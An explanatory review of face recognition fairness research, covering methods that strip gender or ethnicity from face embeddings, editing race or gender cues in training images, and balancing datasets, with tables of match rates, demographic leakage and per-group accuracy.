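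Öztürk and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A version without the similarity term or the stored templates had a TMR of 77.4% and gender leakage of 51.2% when it started from principal components, but a TMR of 1.7% and gender leakage of 71.8% when it started from random values. In a stripped-down version for ethnicity, adding the similarity term raised the TMR from 41.0% to 83.9%. Reconstruction and the stored templates made much less difference.

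### The 2026 comparison

The researchers compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, including PASS, INLP, LEACE, IVE, Multi-IVE and DVPF. The other four are SensitiveNets, which is another form of adversarial training; PFRNet, which matches the groups' averages and variances; FaRM, which trains a network to spread out the templates within each group; and PE-MIU, which cuts the embedding into blocks and stores them in random order.

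All the methods started from the same ArcFace network. Those that need training used 3.1 million images of 8,631 people from VGGFace2. The tests used images of different people, with IJB-C to measure the TMR and gender leakage and RFW to measure ethnicity leakage.

Four kinds of attacker tried to predict the demographic group from the finished templates: a linear classifier, a neural network with four hidden layers, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour method, which takes a vote among the most similar labelled templates. Each was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for each group, so an attacker that calls everyone male gets 50% however many men there are. Leakage was the best attacker's score. The best of several noisy scores tends to land slightly above chance even if no demographic signal remains, so the researchers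 counted scores up to 52.5% for gender and 27.5% for ethnicity as near chance.

The table gives each method's highest TMR at or below a given leakage. A dash means no version of the method had leakage that low.

| Method | Gender ≤ 52.5% | ≤ 55% | ≤ 60% | Ethnicity ≤ 27.5% | ≤ 30% | ≤ 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | – | 72.9% | 79.9% |
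| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | – | 64.7% | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| IVE | – | 54.8% | 79.3% | – | 54.2% | 78.5% |
| Random coordinates | 4.0% | 31.6% | 69.1% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 79.0% |

PASS, INLP, LEACE and SensitiveNets never reduced gender leakage to 70%. At leakage limits of up to 60% for gender and 30% for ethnicity, TEMPER leads the next best method by at least 4.2 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by which people were in the test. The researchers chose the best version of each method by its test results, which probably helped TEMPER a little because it had 35 versions for gender, while PE-MIU had five.

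When the TMR falls from 97.6% to 82.4%, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises from 2.4% to 17.6%, so a system that wrongly rejected one genuine user in 42 would reject more than one in six. At an FMR of 0.01%, which is closer to the setting many systems use, the TMR falls from 96.3% to 71.0% when gender is removed and to 67.0% when ethnicity is removed.

The near-chance figure for gender is imprecise. A 42-dimension version of TEMPER kept a TMR of 88.2% with leakage that rounds to 52.5% but must have been just over the limit. Retraining with different random seeds changed leakage by up to 0.8 points, so whether a version meets the limit is partly luck. Reducing gender leakage to near chance therefore lowers accuracy by roughly 9 to 15 points.

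### Where the accuracy goes

Most of this loss doesn't come from removing gender itself. In the simple model discussed earlier, removing gender doubles the FMR and removing a four-way ethnicity label quadruples it. A stricter threshold can cut the original network's FMR tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, while lowering TMR by only 1.3 points. Offsetting either increase should therefore lower TMR by less than 1.3 points. TEMPER's loss is more than ten times 1.3 points, so it must also destroy information that distinguishes people within a group.

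Much of the accuracy loss comes from shortening the template. At 42 dimensions, plain principal components give a true match rate (TMR) of 92.0% and gender leakage of 70.7%. TEMPER's mildest version at the same length has practically the same TMR, 92.1%, but its leakage is 54.5%, so the adversarial training removed most of the remaining gender signal with almost no further loss of accuracy. A heavier weight λ reduced leakage by only a few more points, to 51.7%, and lowered the TMR to 81.0%.

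TEMPER did not hide gender without shortening the template. At 256 dimensions, gender leakage stayed above 95% regardless of the weight. It is unclear whether a better method could hide gender in a long template. The proof that recognition and removal can't both be perfect doesn't rule out a much smaller accuracy loss than TEMPER's.

Most of the accuracy loss does not show up on LFW, which is an easy test. The near-chance versions of TEMPER scored 97.2% with gender removed and 96.2% with ethnicity removed, compared with 99.8% for the original network. Even the 2.6-point drop for gender raises the number of mistakes on the test's 6,000 pairs from 12 to about 168.

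Results on RFW suggest that IJB-C may understate the loss of accuracy for some uses. The version of TEMPER with a TMR of 94.2% on IJB-C reached only 75.4% on RFW, down from 96.8% without removal. IJB-C's combined templates average out some of the noise, while RFW compares single photographs. The size of the drop is uncertain because so few non-mated pairs set the RFW threshold.

### When low leakage doesn't mean removal

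Testing with the classifier used in training can understate leakage, as testing with linear classifiers can after LEACE. In one variant of TEMPER, the penalty depended on the training classifier's predictions for a noisy copy of each template, but the system stored the template without the noise. This variant could avoid the penalty by shrinking the differences between templates until the noise obscured them. The shrinking hides nothing in the stored templates because the final rescaling undoes it. The training classifier never got above 51.8% on gender, while a neural network trained afterwards on the stored templates got at least 62.2%.

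Even a new classifier can fail for trivial reasons. With a heavy penalty, the same variant produced nearly identical templates, with an average similarity of 0.998 between different people. A neural network trained on the raw templates classified everyone as male and scored 50.0%. Another network scored 70.4% after the researchers rescaled its inputs to make small differences count and gave the two sexes equal weight in training.

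Sometimes leakage is low only because the templates have become useless. One version of DVPF had gender leakage of 50.5%, but its TMR was below 0.1%, and mated and non-mated pairs had the same average similarity, 0.995. Öztürk and colleagues call this representation collapse. Without the TMR, readers can't tell from a leakage figure whether a method succeeded or collapsed.

PE-MIU, by contrast, removes nothing from the embedding. It relies on attackers not knowing the order of the blocks, and the system finds the best alignment whenever it compares two templates. But the numbers in an embedding are correlated in the same ways for everyone, and these correlations reveal where each block belongs. With blocks of 64 numbers, the researchers recovered more than 99.9% of the positions, and gender leakage returned to 95.6%. Their attack recovered few positions with blocks of 16 or fewer, the sizes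 used in the table, though a better attack might recover more.

TEMPER's results got worse when attackers had more suitable training data. The main attackers were trained on VGGFace2, where 77% of the images labelled for ethnicity show Caucasian people, and tested on other datasets. Öztürk and colleagues also split each test set into two halves with no people in common, and trained attackers on one half to attack the other. Gender leakage stayed near chance for the shortest version they tested this way, which had 22 dimensions, but no version kept ethnicity leakage near chance. The two lowest ethnicity results were 28.7% and 30.0%, and leakage from the version with a TMR of 95.0% rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. The table's ethnicity figures therefore apply only to an attacker with less relevant data.

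### The effect on men and women

Öztürk and colleagues measured fairness at a milder setting, where gender leakage was 57.0% and the true match rate was 94.2%. Before removal, the false match rate for women was 1.8 times that for men. Afterwards, the two rates were within about 8% of each other, and the Gini index of the false match rates fell from 0.29 to 0.04.

The false match rate fell for pairs of men and for pairs of women, although the researchers kept the overall rate at 0.1%. A larger share of the false matches must therefore have been between a man and a woman. This agrees with what Gong and colleagues saw in DebFace.

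After removal, the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose to 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men, and its Gini index fell only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27. With two groups, this index is the difference between the rates divided by their sum, so 0.31 means that women's FNMR was originally about 1.9 times men's. The overall FNMR was then about 2.4%, so the gap between women and men can't have been much more than two percentage points. Removal widened it to 3.3 points, even though the ratio between the rates fell slightly.

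Hiding gender may not be what evened out the false matches. PE-MIU brought men's and women's FMRs to within about 4% of each other without using labels or removing information. TEMPER also reduced the Gini index of the four ethnic groups' FMRs from 0.30 to 0.12, in the version from which the better-informed attackers could still predict ethnicity 53.4% of the time. More equal false match rates evidently don't require near-complete removal of demographic information, so a system that only needs equal rates may be able to avoid most of the accuracy loss that such removal causes.

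### From embeddings to training images

These experiments changed embeddings, or the network that produces them, but not the training photographs. None of them trained a new network on faces with the gender removed, so the 15-point loss is not an estimate of how much accuracy would be lost by training on such a dataset. That loss could be larger, because a network trained on edited faces might never learn some useful features. The network would also have to recognise unedited faces when in use, and could pick up gender from them again.

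The conflict between preserving identity and hiding the group carries over from embeddings to images, as do the problems with testing. An existing gender classifier's failure on edited faces may be no better evidence that gender information has been removed than the fooled classifier was in the TEMPER experiment. Training a new classifier on the edited faces is a stronger test. The images also need a control that ignores demographic labels. For embeddings that control was dropping dimensions, and for photographs it could be ordinary blurring, which makes both gender and identity harder to recognise.

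## If race or gender cues are edited out of face images, can the images still be used for training?

Training a large network on greyscale photographs barely reduces its recognition accuracy, but greyscale hides little about a person's race. There is little evidence on stronger edits. The main experiment that trained networks on race-altered faces, from 2020, kept the original photographs in the training set. There seems to be no such experiment for faces with the gender cues removed.

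### Showing each person in four races

Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, tried to make race useless to the network instead of erasing it. If the training set shows the same man as African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, any feature that depends on race moves the embeddings of his images further apart. This raises ArcFace or any similar loss, so the network should learn to ignore race.

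They made the extra images with CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. No photographs exist of one person in two races, so CycleGAN trains two generators together. *G* turns faces from group A into faces from group C, and *F* does the reverse. Besides fooling the discriminators, the generators have to keep this loss low:

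$$L_{\mathrm{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is a face from A and *y* is a face from C. The loss is small if converting a face to the other group and back restores its original form. No recognition network checks whether *G*(*x*) still looks like the same person. The method instead assumes that *G* has discarded little if *F* can restore the original.

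Six such models covered all twelve directions between the four groups. Yucer and colleagues applied them to two versions of VGGFace2. One was a balanced subset of 1,200 people, 300 per group, in which every photograph gained three translated copies. The other was the full training set of 8,631 people, in which they translated only the non-Caucasian faces, since Caucasian people were already in the majority. They then trained recognition networks with and without the translated copies and tested them on unaltered faces from RFW. The ArcFace networks had these accuracies:

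| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, originals only | 80.91% | 81.78% | 86.86% | 83.70% | 83.31% |
| Balanced, with translations | 81.28% | 82.83% | 85.95% | 84.72% | 83.69% |
| Full, originals only | 89.45% | 87.61% | 94.71% | 91.21% | 90.75% |
| Full, with translations | 90.10% | 87.73% | 93.72% | 90.50% | 90.51% |

On the full set, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 7.1 points to 6.0. Nearly all of that narrowing came from the 0.99-point drop for Caucasian faces, the best-performing group, rather than from gains for the worst-performing group. Indian faces also did worse. On the balanced set, the drop for Caucasian faces accounts for about 70% of the narrowing. With two other loss functions, Softmax and CosFace, every group improved on the balanced set, but the gap narrowed by only 0.5 and 0.1 points.

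The gains for African and Asian faces are small compared with the noise. RFW has 6,000 pairs per group, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and retraining the same network would add some variation. The gains may also have nothing to do with race. The translations quadrupled the number of images in the balanced set, and extra variants of a face often help a network even if they only change the lighting or the crop. The study did not compare the translations with ordinary variants of that kind.

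The experiment shows that a network can tolerate a large number of race-altered images alongside the originals. It doesn't show that the altered images could replace the originals, because none of the networks trained on translated faces alone.

### When the label stops being true

Every translated image kept the original person's label, which is only useful if the face still looks like them. Yucer and colleagues ran the images through a race classifier, which assigned the intended race to 49% of them. Training CycleGAN for longer on more pairs raised that figure but lowered recognition accuracy. They explain that CycleGAN changes skin colour, eye shape and hair colour first, and then the features that make a face individual, so the label becomes less reliable as the change of race becomes more convincing.

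Many labels could be wrong, because three in every four images in the expanded balanced set are translations. If a fifth of those no longer resembled the person, 15% of the set would be mislabelled. The loss would then pull faces that look like different people towards a single direction, training the network to ignore differences it needs to tell people apart. If the edits fail more often for one group, recognition would probably suffer most for that group.

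One check is to see whether a recognition system still matches the edited face to the person. Chandaliya, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration*, did this for three generators, which they trained on 45,000 Asian, Black and Indian faces and then applied to RFW. One of their recognition systems, a variant of ElasticFace, gave these true match rates (TMRs) for Asian faces, first between real photographs and then between real photographs and versions altered to look Black:

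| Images compared with real photographs | TMR at an FMR of 0.1% | TMR at an FMR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Other real photographs | 99.94% | 99.77% |
| Altered by FGAN | 99.92% | 99.42% |
| Altered by CycleGAN | 97.81% | 88.84% |
| Altered by StarGAN | 90.78% | 57.04% |

(The original table calls these false non-match rates, but its caption calls them verification rates, and they only make sense as match rates.)

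FGAN seems to preserve identity almost perfectly, while StarGAN loses it for nearly half the pairs at the stricter setting. These results probably overstate how well all three generators preserve identity, because Chandaliya and colleagues first discarded the half of the test images with the lowest quality scores. A matcher will also give a high score to a face that has hardly changed. Cheek measurements suggest that FGAN shifted skin tone as intended, but they don't show how much it changed the face's shape. The researchers also show cases in which CycleGAN and StarGAN transferred a woman's identity to a man.

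They recommend such images for building more diverse training sets. However, they only matched the altered faces and never trained a recogniser on them.

### Asking people whether it is still the same person

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) wanted to test recognition systems on generated faces. Because these faces have no true identity, the researchers had people, rather than a recognition system, judge which pairs show the same person.

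The researchers started with 100 random faces from a generator and made six versions of each, showing a man and a woman of each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, giving 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

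Nine people rated each pair of images on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", where 0 is certainly the same person and 1 is certainly different. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and counted the pair as the same person if the average was at most 0.3. For example, if the ratings were 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five would average 0.25, so the pair would count as the same person even though two people rated it 0.75 or higher. The researchers collected 555,000 ratings in total, 432,000 for pairs and 123,000 for the age, expression, gender, skin type and realism of single images.

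Raters mostly agreed with the intended identities, and their judgements didn't differ noticeably between demographic groups. But they disagreed with the intended label for a significant number of pairs, and without human checks those errors would enter a training set. The ratings for a typical pair had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Liang and colleagues call this good consistency, but it is more than one step on a five-point scale, so a single rater would be a poor guide. The researchers also couldn't ensure that raters came from different parts of the world, which matters because people recognise faces from their own group better. Raters may also have relied on shared hairstyles.

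These ratings support changes of pose, lighting, age and expression, but they provide no evidence for race or gender swaps, because Liang and colleagues never asked whether the Black man and the white woman made from one starting face were the same person. They treated the six versions as six different people, while Yucer and colleagues gave the versions of a face in four races a single label. Both choices can be reasonable for their purposes, but a dataset maker who edits race has to justify giving every version the same label.

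The rating method could test whether a race-altered face still looks like the same person. Raters would compare the altered image with a different photograph of that person, because two images made from one photograph share a pose and expression that raters might mistake for a shared identity. They would also rate unedited pairs of the same person and pairs of different people, to show what scores to expect. In *AlignFace* (2026), raters see a real photograph of a face and two edited versions, each with 3 to 15 features changed, and choose the version that is more similar to the original. This finer comparison could help with subtle edits.

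### Fooling a gender classifier while keeping the match

Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, added the identity check that CycleGAN lacks. PrivacyNet edits a photograph so that software misjudges the person's gender, race or age but can still recognise them. The user chooses which attributes to disguise. The generator's loss is

$$L_G=L_{\mathrm{src}}+4L_{\mathrm{attr}}+4L_{m}+4L_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

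- *L*_src is lower when the discriminator takes the edited image for a real one.
- *L*_attr is lower when an attribute classifier sees the chosen target, such as "female" for a photograph of a man.
- *L*_m is the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and edited faces, according to an existing recognition network called VGG-Face.
- *L*_rec is lower when a second pass through the generator restores the original, as in CycleGAN.

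Mirjalili and colleagues trained the generator on about 196,000 images from CelebA, which shows mostly Caucasian people, and MORPH, which shows mostly people with African ancestry. They then tested the edited faces with three recognition systems not used in training. Accuracy stayed close to that for the original photographs on all four test sets. Without *L*_m, the edited faces looked more realistic but matching was much worse.

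The disguise was less complete. The researchers measured it by the classifier's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Disguising race raised this rate from about 1% to about 20% on two datasets and about 10% on two others, so the classifier was still right 80% to 90% of the time. Disguising gender raised the error rate of a commercial classifier to between 20% and 40%, and the error rates of two public classifiers to more than 60%.

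An error rate above 50% means the edit failed to hide gender. It had disguised men as women and women as men, so anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the classifier's answers and be right more than 60% of the time. All the classifiers had learned from ordinary photographs, and ones trained on edited images might identify gender more accurately.

PrivacyNet tested its faces only with existing matching systems and did not train a recogniser on them. It reports no matching results by race or gender, so its effect on the gaps between groups is unknown.

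Good matching may not carry over to training. Mirjalili and colleagues acknowledge that the images may contain visible artefacts, and the term *L*_m rewards any pattern that leads VGG-Face to the right identity, whether or not it looks like part of a face. The success of the other three recognition systems suggests that most of what survives is real facial information. But a network trained on a million such images could learn to rely on traces left by the generator, which would be missing from every face it later met in use. CycleGAN carries a similar risk. It needs to store enough of the original face in the translation to rebuild it, and its loss doesn't distinguish between information stored in the shape of the nose and information stored in a faint texture on the cheek.

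### Removing colour

Greyscale conversion avoids both problems because it can't swap one person's features for another's and it treats every image the same way. *What's color got to do with it?* (Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, 2023) trained networks from scratch on greyscale images, so its results are direct evidence on whether edited images can still be used for training.

The researchers removed the 6% of images that were already grey from WebFace4M, a set of web photographs, leaving 3.9 million images of about 205,000 people. They trained ResNets, a standard network design, with 18, 50 and 101 layers on the colour images and on grey copies, then tested all the networks on five benchmarks of mostly colour photographs (LFW, CFP-FP, AgeDB, CALFW and CPLFW). The colour figures below are averages over five training runs with the ArcFace loss.

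| Network | Five benchmarks, colour training | Grey training | IJB-C TMR at an FMR of 0.01%, colour training | Grey training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.13% | 95.16% | 94.57% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.19% | 96.88% | 96.78% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.48% | 97.28% | 97.24% |

The smallest network lost 0.6 points on IJB-C, while the largest had no measurable drop. With a different loss function, AdaFace, the largest network lost 0.16 points on the same benchmark, a tiny but statistically significant amount. Grey images also take up less disk space. Bhatta and colleagues filled the saved space with more grey photographs, for 5.5 million in total. The largest ArcFace network trained on this set reached 97.38% when tested on grey images.

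Colour is a poor guide to identity in web photographs because lighting and cameras change it so much. Researchers took ten photographs of each of 200 people, calculated the average skin colour in each photograph, and then found the other photograph closest to it in colour. The match rarely showed the same person, and the results came closer to chance as the researchers included more people. When they restricted a network's first layer to a single filter, the network learned by itself to convert the picture to greyscale.

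Greyscale is a weak way to remove demographic signal, however. The usual conversion gives each pixel a brightness of

$$0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

where *R*, *G* and *B* are its red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A light skin colour of (230, 190, 165) becomes 199, while a dark one of (95, 60, 45) becomes 69. The hue has gone, but the difference between light and dark is still obvious, and the shapes of the features haven't changed at all. According to *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), verification models do better on people with lighter skin, and also on people with redder rather than yellower skin. Greyscale could only address the difference in hue.

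Bhatta and colleagues compared colour and grey versions of the same pairs of images, for Black and white men and women, using an ArcFace network and a commercial system, both trained in colour. The two versions got almost the same similarity scores (the correlation was about 0.97 and 0.96), and neither version favoured any group. So removing colour when a system is in *use* doesn't change the gaps between groups. They don't report error rates by group for the networks trained on grey images, though it would be surprising if those networks had much smaller gaps.

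### Diffusion editors

Most current image editors use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in a series of small corrections. The user supplies a photograph and a written instruction, and the result usually looks far better than CycleGAN's. These editors can change race on request. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, a 2026 paper, uses instructions that specify one of ten combinations of race and gender and call for changes "consistent with the original person's identity and age". It uses the edited images to test models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. For that purpose, the clothes and background had to stay the same, but the edited person didn't have to pass as the original.

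It is doubtful whether an instruction to change someone's sex while preserving their identity makes sense. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), which uses a diffusion editor to swap the apparent sex of people in photographs, describes this as impossible in practice. It instead alters features such as the beard and hairline, which is enough to test an image classifier.

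Edited faces can be useful training data when the label doesn't depend on identity. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that adding edited faces improved the training of a system that detects facial muscle movements, more than other ways of coping with scarce data did. But in that study the editor sets the feature that the label describes. If it adds a raised eyebrow, "raised eyebrow" is the right label even if the face now looks like someone else's.

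Current image editors also change people's apparent race when the instructions don't call for it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open-weight editors on 84 portraits, evenly divided among seven racial groups, using 20 instructions such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. Two AI models scored the 5,040 results. Depending on the editor, skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the images. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. Apparent race changed in 14% of edits to portraits of Indian people and 1% of edits to portraits of white people.

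Human raters confirmed that skin tone changed by different amounts in different groups, but their scores showed less lightening than the AI models' scores did. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means the most lightening, the three editors averaged about 3.2 from human raters and 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI models on the same images. Adding a description of the person's skin, eyes, nose and hair to the instruction helped a good deal. For the editor that drifted most, it cut the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits and 0.06 for white ones.

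Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, found unwanted changes in simpler edits too. They edited photographs of celebrities with four successive instructions to change hair, accessories or pose, and used a recognition network to compare each result with other photographs of the same celebrity. Most of the six editors kept more than 70% of the original similarity score, but the share of people still recognisable would depend on the threshold for a match. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, with more for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people. Nair and colleagues left out changes to the nose and jawline because these affect identity, but a convincing change of race would often need them.

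Neither study trained a recogniser on the edited images. If these editors produced a training set, the unwanted changes would most affect some of the groups that debiasing is supposed to help. White faces would change relatively little, while darker-skinned people would have more altered faces labelled as theirs.

### The experiment that is missing

To test this directly, researchers would edit the race or gender cues in every photograph of a real dataset with a current diffusion editor. They would then train two networks of the same design from scratch, one on the originals and one on only the edited images. They would test both on unedited photographs and compare false match and false non-match rates for each group at a common threshold. They would also train new classifiers to measure how much demographic information remained in the edited images and in the embeddings, and have human raters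 check a sample of the labels.

The test would also need a third training set, in which the same editor alters each face about as strongly but keeps the person's apparent race and gender. That set would have similar artefacts and, with luck, a similar number of wrong labels. Any accuracy lost by training on it would then be due to using the editor at all, and any further loss from training on the race- or gender-edited set would be due to removing the demographic cues.

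## Does balancing a dataset of real faces cost accuracy, and does it close the gaps?

Balancing a dataset of real faces reduces accuracy only slightly if the number of people stays the same, but it can reduce accuracy much more if developers balance the groups by removing people. Balancing often narrows the gaps between ethnic groups without closing them, and training on equal numbers of men and women doesn't give them equal error rates. When a gap narrows, it is often mainly because results get worse for the best-served group.

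### Discarding people or collecting more

Developers can balance a skewed dataset by discarding people from its larger groups or by collecting more for its smaller ones. Discarding people cuts every group to the size of the smallest. If there are *g* groups and the smallest makes up a fraction *p* of the people, the balanced set keeps a fraction *gp* of them. For example, if the rarest of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender made up 1% of a dataset, balancing it this way would discard 92% of the people.

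Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, cut VGGFace2 and MS1MV2 (a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M) to equal numbers of men and women. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, wanted four equal ethnic groups, but found only about 2,000 Indian people among the 100,000 in MS-Celeb-1M.

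| Dataset and attribute | Smallest group | People before | People after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, gender | 3,477 women | 8,631 | 6,954 | 19% |
| MS1MV2, gender | 22,499 women | 82,062 | 44,998 | 45% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, ethnicity | about 2,000 Indian people | about 100,000 | about 8,000 | 92% |

The last row is hypothetical, because Wang and Deng collected more people instead. They used Google to find photographs of other Asian and Indian celebrities, cleaned the results, and produced BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each group. But the new photographs may differ from the old ones in other ways. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that the Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-Balancedface tend to fill more of the picture than those in RFW, while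 African and Caucasian faces are about the same size in both.

Discarding people to balance a dataset also makes it smaller, so a drop in accuracy may come entirely from the smaller size. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of size alone by removing people from BUPT-Balancedface at random, which kept the groups equal. Average accuracy on RFW was 94.79% with all 28,000 people, 94.36% with 24,500 and 91.75% with 14,000. Halving the dataset raised the error rate by 58%, from 5.21% to 8.25%.

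### Training on equal numbers of men and women

Albiero and colleagues trained 42 networks from scratch, one for each combination of two datasets, three loss functions and seven gender mixes. The loss functions were softmax (plain classification without a margin), triplet loss, and a combined margin loss closely related to ArcFace. The test images were mugshots of white and African American people from MORPH, high-quality photographs taken at the University of Notre Dame, and web images from IJB-B, a dataset related to IJB-C.

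The margin loss and MS1MV2 made the most accurate combination. These are its true match rates (TMRs) at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%:

| Test images | Full set: men | Women | Balanced set: men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, white | 99.81% | 99.39% | 99.65% | 99.09% |
| MORPH, African American | 99.93% | 99.70% | 99.88% | 99.59% |
| Notre Dame | 100% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.99% |
| IJB-B | 52.42% | 25.67% | 39.99% | 22.31% |

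On the mugshots, balancing made results slightly worse for both sexes and slightly widened the gap between them. On IJB-B, the gap shrank from 27 points to 18 because results fell by 12 points for men and only 3 for women. The balanced set still contained every woman from the full set, so women's results fell because the network had seen fewer men.

With softmax, by contrast, balancing improved the results for both sexes on every test. Oddly, men's results improved even though the network was trained on at least a third fewer men. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of these differences.

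The researchers also made five smaller training sets, all of the same size, with different proportions of women. Because the size is constant, differences between them should reflect the mix. The table shows how many points higher men's TMR was than women's, again for the margin loss and MS1MV2:

| Women in training set | MORPH, white | MORPH, African American | Notre Dame | IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
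| 0% | 4.56 | 1.93 | 0.14 | 18.40 |
| 25% | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 20.43 |
| 50% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.04 | 24.59 |
| 75% | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 13.99 |
| 100% | −6.80 | −3.56 | −0.36 | 15.93 |

The gap was smallest on all four tests when the training set was 75% women. The paper's abstract says that a mostly male set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion contradict this. On the white mugshots, going from 50% to 75% women lowered men's accuracy by 0.65 points and raised women's by only 0.12, so the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy fell for men. On the African American mugshots, women gained 0.41 points and men lost 0.29.

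TMR for women was usually highest when the training set included some men. Across all the losses and datasets, an all-female training set gave the highest TMR for women in 6 of 24 comparisons, while an all-male set gave the highest TMR for men in 20 of 24.

Discarding people may also reduce accuracy more for women than for men. The balanced set of 45,000 people and the 50% set of 22,500 have the same gender mix, but on the white mugshots the smaller set lowered women's TMR by 1.64 points and men's by 0.41, which tripled the gap between them. The networks for the smaller sets trained for half as many steps, which may explain part of the loss. On IJB-B the smaller set did better for both sexes, a sign of how erratic the results on that test are.

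A companion study, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020), examined the similarity scores of networks trained on the gender-balanced versions of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, using the MORPH and Notre Dame images and AFD, a collection of web photographs of Asian people. On all three, women's mated and non-mated scores were still closer together than men's, which makes errors more likely, although this difference between women and men shrank on the Notre Dame images.

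They also found that two groups can have similar TMRs at very different thresholds. With an ordinary ArcFace network, the threshold that gave men an FMR of one in 100,000 on the mugshots and Notre Dame images gave women an FMR of about one in 10,000. A system with a single threshold would falsely match women about ten times as often as men.

### Balancing by ethnicity

Wang and Deng compared BUPT-Balancedface with BUPT-Globalface, which has 38,000 people in roughly the proportions of the world's population. The networks had these accuracies on RFW:

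| Loss and training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Globalface | 95.62% | 91.97% | 90.85% | 89.98% | 92.10% |
| Softmax, Balancedface | 94.18% | 92.82% | 91.23% | 91.42% | 92.41% |
| ArcFace, Globalface | 97.37% | 95.68% | 94.55% | 93.87% | 95.37% |
| ArcFace, Balancedface | 96.18% | 94.67% | 93.72% | 93.98% | 94.64% |

With softmax, the balanced set helped the three worse-served groups. With ArcFace, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 3.5 points to 2.5, but the worst group's accuracy didn't rise. African faces gained 0.11 points and every other group lost around a point. Similarly, in the gender experiments, balancing helped with softmax but mostly lowered accuracy with a margin loss. Here, too, size may explain part of the drop, because the balanced set has 10,000 fewer people.

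A second experiment by Wang and Deng kept the dataset at 12,000 people and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, using a version of softmax. Average accuracy barely changed, from 86.62% to 86.44%, but the gap between Caucasian and African faces grew from 5.5 points to 7.7. They didn't test an equal split, but over this range a more even mix narrowed the gap without lowering average accuracy.

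Recent studies support the claim that balance helps but isn't enough. *Frequency Matters* (2025) left each ethnic group out of BUPT-Balancedface in turn. The complete set gave the highest average accuracy, 93.98%, and leaving out a group sharply reduced accuracy for that group. Only leaving out Caucasian faces made accuracy more equal across the four groups, but it also caused a large drop in accuracy for Caucasian faces.

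The newest comparison is less favourable to balancing. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained ArcFace networks on the same two BUPT sets and tested each with one threshold for all groups. On RFW, training on the unbalanced set gave a TMR of 78.5%, against 74.1% for the balanced set, and more equal false non-match rates (FNMRs) across groups (a Gini index of 0.06 against 0.13).

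On BFW, a test set with eight groups defined by ethnicity and gender, the balanced set had a higher TMR, 76.6% against 74.9%. Its FMRs were much more equal, with a Gini index of 0.44 against 0.82, though its FNMRs were less equal. The RFW and BFW results may disagree because RFW uses the most difficult non-mated pairs its creators could find within each ethnic group, while BFW uses random ones.

The Gini index of the false match rates on RFW was 0.64 for both training sets, but RFW has too few non-mated pairs to show whether balancing evened out those rates.

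Linghu and colleagues also advise against judging fairness by each group's accuracy, which is how most studies using RFW judge it. Those studies usually pick the best threshold for each group separately, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in use.

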